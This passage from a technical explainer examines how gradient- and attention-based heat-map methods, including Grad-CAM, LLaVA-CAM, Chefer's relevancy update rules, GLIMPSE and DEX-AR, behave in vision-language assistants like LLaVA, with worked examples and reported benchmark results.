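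The software gives no warning, because the gradient tensor exists and has real values at position $N$, with rows of zeros at the image positions. Dividing the map by its maximum then gives 0/0, and tools that add a tiny constant to prevent this show a uniform color. In the Transformers library, the list of hidden states starts with the embeddings, so the last entry is the final output and the second-to-last is the last usable one. A simple check is to add a small random vector to the image positions of the chosen tensor and continue the forward pass from there. If the logit stays exactly the same, the tensor is too late in the model.

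A more misleading error occurs when the code averages the gradient over the whole sequence instead of only the image positions. The average then includes the gradient from position $N$, so the channel weights are no longer zero. Applying them to the image positions produces a detailed heat map, although the logit doesn't depend on any of the vectors at those positions.

### When Grad-CAM turns into the output classifier

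When Li and colleagues compared their Token Activation Map (TAM) with several older methods, Grad-CAM and CAM got identical scores. They explain that the two are equivalent in these assistants because there is no pooling between the features and the classifier, so the gradient is the classifier's weights.

In symbols, let $F_i$ be the vector at position $i$ after the final normalization layer. Since $s_c = e_c \cdot F_N$, the gradient with respect to $F_N$ is $e_c$. Using $e_c$ as the channel weights at the image positions gives

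$$M_i = \max(0,\; e_c \cdot F_i),$$

which is CAM, and needs no backward pass. The equivalence depends on taking the gradient at position $N$ and applying it somewhere else. At the image positions themselves the gradient is zero, so the formula at the start of this section would give a blank map.

Suppose $e_{\text{red}} = (2, -1)$ and the final vectors are (2, 1) at position $N$, (1, 2) at the bus and (3, 0) at the sign. The logit for "red" is 3, and the map gives the bus 0 and the sign 6. If we replace the sign's final vector with zeros, its map value drops to 0 but the logit is still 3.

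The map shows how high "red" would score if the model predicted a word at each image position. This is useful for finding objects because the vectors at these positions gradually come to resemble the vocabulary vectors of words for what is there, even though the model is never trained to predict words at those positions. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki used a similar map, the cosine of the angle between $e_c$ and the final vector, to outline objects from short descriptions in RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a simple threshold, the overlap with the annotated outlines on one validation set was 66.2%, compared with 63.2% for a map of word probabilities. The cosine ignores the length of each vector. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that without this correction, a few image tokens with very long vectors can dominate the map. Ordinary Grad-CAM multiplies the same kind of vectors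 without correcting for length, so it probably has this weakness too.

A more basic problem with using the CAM map to explain an answer is that the map for a given word doesn't depend on the question. The causal mask prevents the question from affecting the vectors at LLaVA's image positions, so the map for "red" is identical for "What color is the bus?" and "What color is the sign?", although the model should use different parts of the image to answer them. Grad-CAM at an earlier layer avoids this problem because the gradients differ between the two questions, even though the features are the same. CAM can also draw a map for "zebra" when the model never wrote the word. TAM subtracts the maps of earlier words, so its result depends on the context, but it still doesn't measure what position $N$ drew from the image.

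### LLaVA-CAM

*From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2024) adapts Grad-CAM to LLaVA as LLaVA-CAM. The method builds on Smooth Grad-CAM++, which changes the original Grad-CAM in two ways. The Grad-CAM++ part replaces the plain average gradient with a weighted average that uses higher-order derivatives, mainly to handle several instances of the same object. The "smooth" part averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image.

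LLaVA-CAM adds up the logits of the answer's tokens, takes the gradient at one layer, weights and sums the channels at the image positions, and keeps the positive part. It repeats this for $N$ copies of the image with Gaussian noise and averages the results:

$$\text{LLaVA-CAM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} M\big(x + \varepsilon_i\big), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of noisy copies and $x$ is the image. The published equations don't specify how to compute the channel weights from the gradients, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the plain average and the Grad-CAM++ version. Averaging over the noisy copies multiplies the running time by $N$.

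The image tokens in LLaVA-1.5 are at positions 35–611, according to Zhang and colleagues. This range contains 576 tokens only if it excludes 611, as Python ranges do. A different system prompt moves the tokens, so it is safer to look up their positions in the actual sequence.

Zhang and colleagues found that the maps were clearest when they read the output of the second normalization layer in each decoder block, after attention and before the feed-forward block. One likely benefit is that normalization brings the vectors to similar lengths, so a few very long ones can't dominate. But this choice also changes what the map covers. If $u_i$ is the residual stream after attention, the layer computes

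$$h_i^{\ell} = u_i + f\big(\text{RMSNorm}(u_i)\big).$$

The gradient at the normalized vector follows only the path through $f$, the feed-forward block, and leaves out everything that $u_i$ carries forward directly. For example, suppose the normalized vector is a single number $y$, and $h = u + 0.1y$. If the gradient at $h$ is 1, the gradient at $y$ is 0.1, and the map doesn't count the direct contribution from $u$. LLaVA-CAM therefore measures how much the feed-forward outputs at the image positions helped the answer, which is only part of what later layers receive from those positions.

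In the examples that Zhang and colleagues show, the maps concentrate on relevant regions in the early or middle layers and become scattered later. To test this, they removed all 576 image tokens from a given layer onward and looked for the layer where LLaVA-1.5-7B no longer needed them, which they called the cliff layer. It was layer 12 for ScienceQA, a set of science questions with long prompts, layer 18 for TextVQA, which asks about text in images, and around layer 30 for captions. For POPE, which asks whether an object is present, they give layer 22 in one place and 24 in another.

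| Task | Accuracy with all image tokens | Accuracy without them from the cliff layer on |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 65.00% | 66.48% |
| TextVQA | 59.34% | 60.02% |
| POPE | 84.70% | 85.51% |

This is good evidence that by the cliff layer the text positions already hold the information the model needs, and it agrees with the link-cutting experiments. A map from a later layer shows information that the model can do without. The test doesn't measure whether the bright regions in the earlier maps are the right ones, and the paper's only evidence for that is example images.

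LLaVA-CAM also divides each map by its maximum, which hides how strong the signal was. A layer whose gradients are a thousand times smaller looks as bright as any other, so comparing signal strength across layers requires the scores from before this step. The rescaling can also mislead when a question doesn't need the image. In one test, the model answered 47.5% of questions correctly with no image tokens, and a rescaled map for one of those answers could look as bright as any other.

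The maps for layer 32 are harder to accept. Zhang and colleagues report that many image features contribute there, and suggest that the model uses the image again before answering, an idea they call speculative. But by the derivation above, the gradient at the image positions is exactly zero where they say they read layer 32. Averaging the maps over noisy copies of the image doesn't change this, because every map is blank. They may have read a different tensor for that layer, or included the gradient from a text position in the average. Their removal test is also evidence against the model using the image again at layer 32, because it removes the image from that layer too and accuracy doesn't fall.

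### SurgXBench

SurgXBench, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, tests whether vision-language models use the right part of the image in surgical videos. It covers three general models (CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA) and three trained on surgical videos. Cheng and colleagues use the name Grad-CAM for three different calculations. For models with a convolutional encoder, they use the original formula. For those with a CLIP-style transformer encoder, they use gradient-weighted attention, accumulated over the layers. For LLaVA, they follow LLaVA-CAM and take the gradient of one answer token's logit.

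The convolutional version had at least some connection to what the model used. For SurgVLP, one of the surgical models, Cheng and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring regions in frames where the correct combination of instrument, action and target was among the model's top five predictions. This pushed the correct combination out of the top five in 28.2% of these frames. In some cases the covered region had nothing to do with the instrument, which suggests the model was relying on the background. Without the same measurement for randomly chosen regions, it is hard to know how much of the effect comes from the map.

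Cheng and colleagues don't specify exactly which tensor they used for LLaVA. They take "visual feature maps" from the last layer of the language model's decoder, and the *Supplementary Material for SurgXBench* (2026) has the same wording. If this means the layer's output at the image positions, the Grad-CAM maps should be blank. The benchmark reports alignment scores for LLaVA, so the researchers presumably used something else, perhaps the layer's input.

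LLaVA's maps overlapped less with the relevant regions than those of CLIP and BLIP, but a map computed at the input to the last layer covers only what the answer position takes from the image in that layer. For most of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested, LLaVA-1.5 no longer needed the image tokens by then. The low overlap could therefore come from the choice of layer as much as from the model, and computing LLaVA's maps at the projector output would be one way to find out. Cheng and colleagues treat the LLaVA maps as a soft measure and add a second method to look for causal links between tokens in the attention weights.

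## Gradient-weighted attention: the relevancy update rules

Gradient-weighted attention combines the links between positions across all layers, so its map can include image information that reached position $N$ through the question. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) give rules for this in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. The rules need only the attention weights and their gradients, which a few hooks on the attention modules can collect, whereas LRP needs custom code for every type of layer.

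### Scoring the links in one layer

One backward pass from the target logit gives the gradient of every attention weight in the model. For each layer, the method multiplies each head's attention matrix $A^h$ by its gradient, entry by entry, sets negative products to zero and averages over the $H$ heads:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\!\big(0,\; \nabla A^h \odot A^h\big), \qquad \nabla A^h = \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^h}.$$

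The entry in row $i$, column $j$ estimates how much position $i$'s attention to position $j$ in that layer raised the answer's score. Suppose a layer has two heads. In the first, the attention weight from $i$ to $j$ is 0.6 and its gradient is 1. In the second, the weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.8. The products are 0.6 and −0.4. The method replaces −0.4 with zero, then averages the two values to get 0.3.

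Attention rollout, an older method that doesn't use gradients, averages the heads' raw attention weights instead. It gives the same result for every possible answer and counts heads irrelevant to the answer as much as any others.

### Adding up the layers

The relevancy matrix $R$ has a row and a column for every position in the sequence. It starts as the identity matrix, because before any attention each position holds only its own information. The method then goes through the layers from first to last and updates

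$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R.$$

When position $i$ attends to position $j$, the product $\bar A R$ passes to $i$ a share of the relevance already accumulated at $j$. Keeping the old $R$ accounts for the residual connection. After the last layer, row $N$ holds the relevance of every position to the answer token, and its image entries form the map.

As an example, take two image tokens, $v_1$ and $v_2$, followed by one text token, $q$, which predicts the answer. The two layers have these nonzero entries:

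| Link | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $v_2$ reads $v_1$ | 0.3 | 0 |
| $q$ reads $v_1$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $q$ reads $v_2$ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| $q$ reads itself | 0 | 0.1 |

In layer 2, only $q$ has nonzero entries, because no other position's output from the last layer can affect the logit. After layer 1, the matrix is

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

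with rows and columns in the order $v_1, v_2, q$. Layer 2 adds to row $q$

$$0.2\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.1\,(0.3, 1, 0) + 0.1\,(0.1, 0.4, 1) = (0.24,\ 0.14,\ 0.1),$$

so the row becomes (0.34, 0.54, 1.1). The last layer alone favors $v_1$, by 0.2 to 0.1, but over both layers $v_2$ leads, mostly because $q$ read it heavily in layer 1. The 1.1 is $q$'s relevance to itself and has to be left out before rescaling the map, or it will make the image entries look faint.

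Each entry is a sum over routes. The 0.34 for $v_1$ consists of 0.2 from the direct link in layer 2, 0.1 from the direct link in layer 1, 0.03 from the route through $v_2$ (0.1 × 0.3), and 0.01 from $q$ attending to itself after attending to $v_1$ (0.1 × 0.1).

For a single answer token we don't need the whole matrix. Row $N$ equals

$$e_N^\top (I + \bar A_L)(I + \bar A_{L-1}) \cdots (I + \bar A_1),$$

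where $e_N$ is a vector with 1 at position $N$ and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying from the left keeps the running result a single row. In the example, it goes from (0, 0, 1) to (0.2, 0.1, 1.1) after layer 2 and to (0.34, 0.54, 1.1) after layer 1. With 700 tokens, this takes about half a million multiplications per layer, compared with 343 million for the full matrix product.

Rescaling the target changes the relative scores in the map as well as its overall brightness, because every $\bar A$ is proportional to the gradient. If we multiply the target by 10, one-link routes grow 10 times and two-link routes 100 times. In the example, the image scores become 7 and 9, and $v_1$ rises from 63% of $v_2$'s score to 78%. For a nearly certain answer, a thousandfold drop in the gradient of the log-probability shrinks one-link routes to a thousandth of their usual size and two-link routes to a millionth,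 so the remaining scores come almost entirely from direct links between the image and $N$. A logit difference avoids this particular problem.

### Models with separate image and text streams

Some models keep image and text in separate streams that exchange information through cross-attention, where positions in one stream attend to positions in the other. For these models, Chefer and colleagues use four relevancy matrices. $R^{tt}$ records the influence of text positions on text positions, and $R^{ii}$ records the influence of image positions on image positions. Both start as identity matrices. $R^{ti}$ records the influence of image positions on text positions, and $R^{it}$ records the reverse. Both start at zero.

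When text positions read other text positions, they pick up whatever those positions hold from either source:

$$R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A^{tt} R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar A^{tt} R^{ti}.$$

When text positions read image positions through cross-attention, the rules are

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\tilde R^{tt})^\top \bar A^{ti} \tilde R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A^{ti} R^{it}.$$

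The second of these updates covers text information that had moved into the image stream and now comes back. Swapping $t$ and $i$ gives the rules for the image stream.

The tilde marks a normalized matrix. The accumulated part of a self-relevancy matrix, $R - I$, is usually small because every entry is multiplied by a gradient. Chefer and colleagues wanted a token's own content and the content it gathered to count equally, so they divide each row of $R - I$ by its sum and then add the identity back. For example, an accumulated row of (0.03, 0.01, 0) becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0), and adding the identity then increases the token's own entry by 1.

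An assistant like LLaVA has one sequence and only self-attention, so the single rule $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$ is enough. To see how it relates to the four matrices, split $R$ and $\bar A$ into image and text blocks. The image comes first, and the causal mask stops image positions from reading text, so $\bar A^{it}$ is zero and $R^{it}$ stays zero. The single rule then becomes

$$R^{ii} \leftarrow R^{ii} + \bar A^{ii} R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A^{tt} R^{tt}, \qquad R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar A^{tt} R^{ti} + \bar A^{ti} R^{ii}.$$

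The term $\bar A^{tt} R^{ti}$ accounts for image relevance that reaches text positions through the question, and $\bar A^{ti} R^{ii}$ accounts for relevance that reaches them directly from the image. The second term is the cross-attention rule without the normalization or the factor $(\tilde R^{tt})^\top$. The reduction is therefore not exact, and results for a two-stream model do not necessarily carry over to a single-sequence one.

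### The 2021 experiments

Chefer and colleagues tested the rules on models current at the time, including LXMERT and VisualBERT. LXMERT has separate image and text streams with cross-attention, while VisualBERT puts image and text into one sequence. Both answer questions about images and predict the answer from a special classification token.

For 10,000 random questions from the VQA validation set, the researchers removed image tokens in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Removing the most relevant tokens first should give a small area, as with the deletion score. They also removed the least relevant tokens first, which should keep accuracy high and give a large area.

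| Method | LXMERT, most relevant first (lower is better) | LXMERT, least relevant first (higher is better) | VisualBERT, most relevant first | VisualBERT, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 51.10 | 63.24 | 49.90 | 68.40 |
| Their earlier LRP-based method | 52.75 | 61.46 | 49.39 | 68.19 |
| Partial LRP | 52.82 | 60.90 | 51.22 | 67.42 |
| Last layer's raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 50.85 | 67.68 |
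| Attention rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 58.41 | 67.44 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 59.21 | 60.08 | 63 | 65.89 |

The earlier method comes from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021). Partial LRP uses LRP only to weight the heads of the last layer. Gradient-weighted attention clearly beat rollout and Grad-CAM, but it led the last layer's raw attention by about 3 points at most on LXMERT and about 1 point on VisualBERT, whose design is closer to LLaVA's. The lead was wider when Chefer and colleagues removed words instead of image tokens. When they removed the most relevant words first on VisualBERT, gradient-weighted attention scored 31.66 and raw attention scored 36.52 (lower is better).

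The method did much better relative to its rivals on DETR, an object detector whose decoder uses cross-attention to draw information from an encoded image. DETR had learned to draw boxes around objects, and the researchers turned each detection's relevancy map into an outline of the object. On 5,000 images from the MSCOCO validation set, average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the earlier LRP-based method, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. An outline counted as correct at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5, and small objects were left out. Chefer and colleagues say that with a stricter threshold, the other methods were only slightly better than chance, while their own was two to three times better.

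They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When each layer's result replaced the old matrix instead of being added to it, DETR's average precision fell from 13.1 to 0.1. Without the normalization, it fell only to 11.7. On LXMERT, dropping the normalization slightly improved the score for removing the most relevant image tokens first, from 51.10 to 50.60 (lower is better).

LXMERT takes as input 36 image regions picked out by an object detector. Choosing the right one out of 36 is much easier than ranking 576 patches, so these results are weak evidence about how well the method works on LLaVA.

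### Moving the rules to LLaVA

In LVLM-Interpret, Ben Melech Stan and colleagues apply the method to the self-attention layers of LLaVA-1.5's language model. The tool also shows how much relevance falls on the image and how much on the text, and they use this to examine failures on MMVP, a set of images that are hard for CLIP-based models.

When asked about an image of a garbage truck, LLaVA said the truck's door was open or closed depending on how the user phrased the question. For the words "open" and "closed", the text had more relevance than the image. When asked the color of a man's shirt, the model answered "yellow" however the question was phrased, and when the researchers recolored the shirt purple or green, the answer changed to match. Here the image had more relevance than the text. Ben Melech Stan and colleagues suggest that answers with low image relevance tend to be easy to sway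 by rewording. That is plausible, but these are two selected examples, and the researchers didn't measure how often the pattern holds.

Comparing text with image this way also favors the text. Suppose there is one head and each vector has two entries. The word "bus" in the question attends to the bus patch in layer 1, and the last position attends to "bus" in layer 2.

- The word's own vector is (1, 0). It gives the patch an attention weight of 0.5, and the patch's value vector is (0, 2), so the word's vector becomes (1, 1).
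- The last position gives the word an attention weight of 0.5 and uses only its second entry, so the logit is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The whole logit comes from the patch. The link from the last position to the word scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the link from the word to the patch scores 0.5 × (2 × 0.5) = 0.5. The update rule therefore gives the word a relevance of 0.5 and the patch 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the word gets twice the patch's relevance even though it only passed on information from the patch.

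The link from the word to the patch already had the right score, because its gradient includes everything that happens later in the model. Multiplying by the layer 2 link counts the later step twice. Link scores are usually well below 1, so each extra step makes a route look much weaker than it was. In LLaVA, this probably understates how much image information travels through the question.

Other researchers have changed the rules for assistants. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) takes the gradient from a cross-entropy loss on selected output tokens instead of from a logit. Because the loss falls as the answer becomes more likely, the gradient's sign must be flipped before negative values are removed. Otherwise, the map will show the links that counted against the answer. *GLIMPSE* (2025) replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted average that favors heads whose attention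 falls where the positive gradients are.

The update rules' measured results on LLaVA are less impressive than those from 2021. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average color and measured the drop in the correct answer's likelihood, relative to its likelihood on the intact image. With LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet photographs, the update rules scored 2.06 and raw attention scored 2.17, where higher is better. On VQAv2 questions, the update rules scored higher, with 0.93 against 0.88. They took 6.2 seconds per image, while raw attention took 0.45. Bousselham and colleagues had no obvious reason to favor raw attention over the update rules, though they were promoting their own method. The weaker results may be partly because the rules degrade in deep decoders, since Vicuna-7B has 32 layers and VisualBERT has only 12.

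### FastRM: predicting the map

Stan and colleagues trained a small network, FastRM, to estimate relevance without the backward pass. It consists of a normalization layer and a single attention head. It takes the language model's final hidden states and gives each image token a probability of being relevant.

The training data came from 10,000 VQA questions with answers averaging 10 tokens, which produced 100,000 maps. Over 90% of the image tokens in these maps scored below 5% of the maximum. Stan and colleagues therefore labeled each token "yes" if it scored at least 30% of the maximum and "no" otherwise. They trained one network for LLaVA-1.5-7B and another for the 13B model.

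| Test set | 7B accuracy | 7B F1 | 13B accuracy | 13B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 0.981 | 0.57 | 0.993 | 0.72 |
| GQA | 0.999 | 0.66 | 0.996 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.998 | 0.84 |

The F1 score is more informative than accuracy here, because a network that answered "no" for every token would also have an accuracy above 0.9. F1 combines the share of predicted tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that the network finds. With an F1 of 0.57, the 7B network gets the general area right but often disagrees with the original about individual patches. It did slightly better on GQA and POPE, which it had not trained on, so it has probably not just memorized the VQA images.

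When Stan and colleagues masked the top-ranked patches first, FastRM fell short of the original maps but lowered accuracy faster than Grad-CAM or a random order. When they masked the least relevant patches first, FastRM was about as good as the original maps.

FastRM proposes using the entropy of its output map, which measures how spread out the map is, as a sign of the vision-language model's confidence. A fast approximation like this makes sense for screening large numbers of answers, but it is less suited to examining a single disputed one. FastRM learned to reproduce gradient-weighted attention, including its errors. It also never computes a gradient for the answer in question, so it can produce a typical-looking map for an unusual case.

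### What the rules leave out

The update rules have no term for value vectors or feed-forward blocks, and they discard negative evidence. Defenders reply that the gradient makes up for much of this. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) point out in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* that the gradient covers all the processing after the attention weight, including the nonlinear steps that rollout ignores.

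For value vectors, the reply is mostly right. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention block's output at position $i$. Since that output is $W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, the weighted link is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot \big(W_O\, \alpha_{ij} v_j\big).$$

The right-hand side is the vector that $j$ sends to $i$, measured in the direction that raises the logit. An image token with an attention weight of 0.9 and a value vector near zero therefore gets a score near zero. We want this for the tokens that Kang and colleagues found draw attention regardless of the word.

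But this holds for one link at a time. In the bus example, both links had correct scores and the map was still wrong, because the rule didn't track which part of the word's vector the last position used. The formula also treats the attention weights as fixed, so a link's score doesn't include the effect of a patch's key drawing attention to that patch and away from something else.

Leaving out the feed-forward blocks doesn't lose any links between positions. These blocks do change which information at a position matters, and the gradient includes this because it passes through every later block. It is only a local measure, however. Suppose two patches contribute $a_1$ and $a_2$ to a feed-forward block that computes

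$$s = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a_1 - a_2),$$

with $a_1 = a_2 = 1$. The logit is 1, and removing both patches lowers it to 0. But a small change to either patch has no effect, so both gradients are zero and both patches are missing from the map. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, argue that multiplying by the attention weight helps here, because a large weight shows importance even where the gradient is small. It can't help when the gradient is exactly zero.

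Chefer and colleagues tried replacing the raw attention weights in $\bar A$ with relevance values from LRP, which follows value vectors and feed-forward blocks explicitly. On LXMERT's image tokens, the score for removing the most relevant tokens first stayed at 51.10, and the score for removing the least relevant first fell slightly, from 63.24 to 62.41. They concluded that LRP was unnecessary. This result supports the reply for the scores within a layer, but it doesn't test how the method combines layers, since both versions used the same update rule.

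Huang and colleagues changed the update rule to weight the old relevance and the newly gathered relevance by gradient times input at each layer, so the balance between the two depends on the vectors. They tested the new rule on 10,000 VQAv2 questions with a model built on CLIP, and it beat the 2021 rules when they removed words. For image patches, they report an improvement only over rollout, so there is little evidence that the change improves the heat maps.

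The method discards negative evidence. The gradient is negative when a link counts against the answer, but the method sets negative contributions to zero in each head before averaging across heads. If one head contributes 0.2 and another −0.6, the average is −0.2, but the method records 0.1. A patch that lowered the answer's score overall can therefore appear on the map as support.

Cui and colleagues tried keeping the sign in ViT, an image classifier. In pictures of two animals, the signed maps marked the named animal as positive and the other as negative, whereas the original rule often gave both some positive relevance. In pictures of one animal, the signed maps were poor and sometimes pointed to the background. Cui and colleagues think this is because all 1,000 classes rely on the same region, which leaves no clear place for the negative relevance. A third version, which used only the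 gradient's size, didn't distinguish between classes at all. They show example images but give no deletion scores for the three versions. The signed rule is also flawed because two negative links in a row multiply to a positive one.

For an assistant, it is probably safer to keep the cutoff and start the backward pass from a logit difference. We can run a second pass from $s_{\text{blue}} - s_{\text{red}}$ to see what counted against "red" and for "blue", then show the two maps side by side. A patch that helps one head and hurts another will appear in both maps.

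## Correcting gradient-weighted attention in deep language models

Chefer and colleagues tested their update rule, $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$, on models much shallower than current assistants. The 2025 GLIMPSE paper, which introduces a variant of the method, applied the original rule to all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's language model and compared the maps with records of where people looked. The agreement was negative with all 64 layers but positive with only the last 12, and GLIMPSE's own weighting raised it further.

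### What goes wrong over 64 layers

The comparison used VQA-HAT, a dataset that records which regions of a blurred photograph people sharpened to answer a question about it. GLIMPSE kept the open-ended questions with at least three such records and averaged the records for each question.

They compared each map with the human attention record using two scores, rank correlation and normalized scanpath saliency (NSS). Rank correlation measures how similarly the two rank all the locations. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and negative for a partly reversed order. NSS rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the 5% of locations that people attended to most. An NSS of 1 means the map is one standard deviation brighter at those locations than its overall average.

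| Method | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
| 2021 rule, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |
| 2021 rule, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.248 |

GLIMPSE's developers think that noise from the early layers builds up as the rule goes through the model. The causal mask probably makes this worse. Suppose there are three image tokens, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, followed by a text token $q$ that predicts the answer. Each token reads every earlier token, and every link scores 0.1 in every layer. The update rule gives these relevances for $q$:

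| Layers | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 2.74 | 1.86 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 88.4 | 26.6 | 6.4 |

The text token attends to all three image tokens equally, but after 64 layers $v_1$ has 14 times the relevance of $v_3$. The extra relevance reaches $v_1$ through $v_2$ and $v_3$. Some of it is legitimate, because those tokens carry information from $v_1$, but the rule adds relevance to $v_1$ for that information without subtracting any from $v_2$ or $v_3$. The number of routes grows quickly with depth. In 64 layers, a single link can occur in 64 places, a pair of links in 2,016 and a chain of three in 41,664.

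Image tokens usually run row by row from the top left, so this effect brightens the top of the map whatever the picture shows. The amount of brightening depends on the size of the link scores. At 0.001 per link, $v_1$ and $v_3$ receive nearly equal scores after 64 layers, 0.068 and 0.064. A real image has hundreds of tokens and far more routes, so even small link scores can add up. This bias might explain part of the negative correlation, since people rarely look mainly at the top of a photograph.

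### How GLIMPSE reweights the layers

GLIMPSE keeps the basic idea of multiplying attention by its gradient, but adds weights at several points:

1. Within each layer, its gradient-based weighted average over the heads gives a matrix $E_\ell$.
2. It gives each layer a weight $\alpha_\ell$, which depends on the size of the layer's gradients and on its depth. Later layers get more weight.
3. It accumulates the weighted matrices from the first layer to the last and reads off a map for each answer token.
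4. It combines these maps into one for the whole answer. Tokens count for more if they are closely tied to the prompt and if the model gave them a high probability.

As printed, the accumulation step works out to

$$R \leftarrow (2I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)R = 2\left(I + \tfrac{\alpha_\ell}{2} E_\ell\right)R,$$

whereas the 2021 rule has a single identity matrix. Over 64 layers, the factor of 2 in front multiplies everything by about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Rescaling the map removes this factor, but in float16 the numbers overflow after 16 layers. Rescaling doesn't undo the halving of $\alpha_\ell$, which weakens long routes more than short ones, just as a smaller target does. The extra identity therefore favors direct links from the image to the answer over routes through the question. It could be a misprint or deliberate damping. Anyone running the code should check which version it uses, because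 layer weights tuned for one may not suit the other.

GLIMPSE's developers changed one part at a time to see what mattered:

| Version | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.014 | 0.248 |
| No depth weighting | −0.210 | −0.167 |
| No weighting by layer relevance | 0.918 | 0.213 |
| Plain average over heads | 0.990 | 0.239 |
| No weighting of answer tokens | 0.780 | 0.172 |
| Last 38 layers only | 1.012 | 0.248 |
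| Last 20 layers only | 0.984 | 0.237 |
| Last 20 layers, no depth weighting | 0.490 | 0.171 |

Without depth weighting, GLIMPSE does no better than the 2021 rule over all layers. Once depth weighting is added, leaving out the first 26 layers changes almost nothing, so they contribute very little to the finished map. The head weights are the most obvious change to the formula, but they add only 0.024 to the NSS.

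Weighting the answer tokens can make a mistake harder to trace in the combined map. In one example, the model described several dishes and mentioned noodles that weren't there. The map for "noodles" highlighted a region with nothing like noodles in it. Because the model had given the word a low probability, GLIMPSE reduced its share of the combined map. This gives a cleaner picture of the whole answer, but someone investigating the mistake needs the separate map for "noodles".

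### Normalizing each layer

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* stops the numbers from growing by normalizing every layer. Its method adds the identity to the link scores and divides each row by its sum,

$$M_\ell(i,j) = \frac{\bar A_\ell(i,j) + \delta_{ij}}{\sum_k \big(\bar A_\ell(i,k) + \delta_{ik}\big)},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. It then multiplies the matrices of the last $K$ layers. The last layer's matrix has to be on the left if the row for position $N$ is to trace the answer back. Every row of the product sums to 1, so the total relevance stays the same at any depth.

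However, normalizing doesn't remove the drift toward early tokens. In the example with three image tokens, 12 normalized layers give $v_1$ 65% of the relevance, $v_2$ 23% and $v_3$ 8%, which is more uneven than without normalization. After 64 layers, $v_1$ has 99.7%. Because the causal mask lets $v_1$ attend only to itself, relevance that reaches $v_1$ stays there. In a real assistant, the first position usually belongs to the system prompt, so relevance would slowly shift from the image to that position. Limiting the product to the last $K$ layers is therefore essential to the method.

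The study used these maps to test how the wording of a counting question changes a model's attention to an image. It gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Kimi-VL-A3B synthetic images with textured backgrounds. When the prompt named the objects' color or shape, the maps overlapped more with the objects and less with the background. The patterns were much the same for images with fewer than 10 objects and with more than 30, although the models made far larger errors on the crowded images. A map can cover the right objects while the model miscounts them, so overlap alone doesn't establish whether the map marks the evidence the model used for its count.

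### Scoring each layer separately

DEX-AR, the method that Bousselham and colleagues propose, avoids multiplying layers altogether. At each layer $\ell$, it applies the model's output classifier to the vector at position $N$. This gives the score $s_c^\ell$ that the answer token would get if the model stopped there. DEX-AR then takes the gradient of that score with respect to the attention weights of the same layer only:

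$$G_j^{\ell,h} = \frac{\partial s_c^\ell}{\partial \alpha_{Nj}^{\ell,h}}.$$

Each head $h$ gets a weight based on its largest gradient over the image tokens and its largest gradient over the text tokens:

$$w^{\ell,h} = \max\!\Big(0,\; \max_{j \in \text{image}} G_j^{\ell,h} - \max_{j \in \text{text}} G_j^{\ell,h}\Big).$$

A head with maxima of 0.8 for the image and 0.3 for the text gets a weight of 0.5. If the maxima are swapped, it gets 0. The map is the sum of $w^{\ell,h} G_j^{\ell,h}$ over all heads and layers.

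Since the layers are added instead of multiplied, relevance can't compound with depth. DEX-AR also takes only 0.71 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, about a ninth as long as the update rules. But it uses only the row for position $N$, so it misses any image information that reached the question tokens earlier.

DEX-AR also leaves out the attention weight. Suppose one patch has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 1, while another has a weight of 0.001 and a gradient of 2. The first patch contributed 0.5 to the score and the second only 0.002, but DEX-AR gives the second twice the value of the first. The map therefore partly shows which patches would support the word if the model attended to them more.

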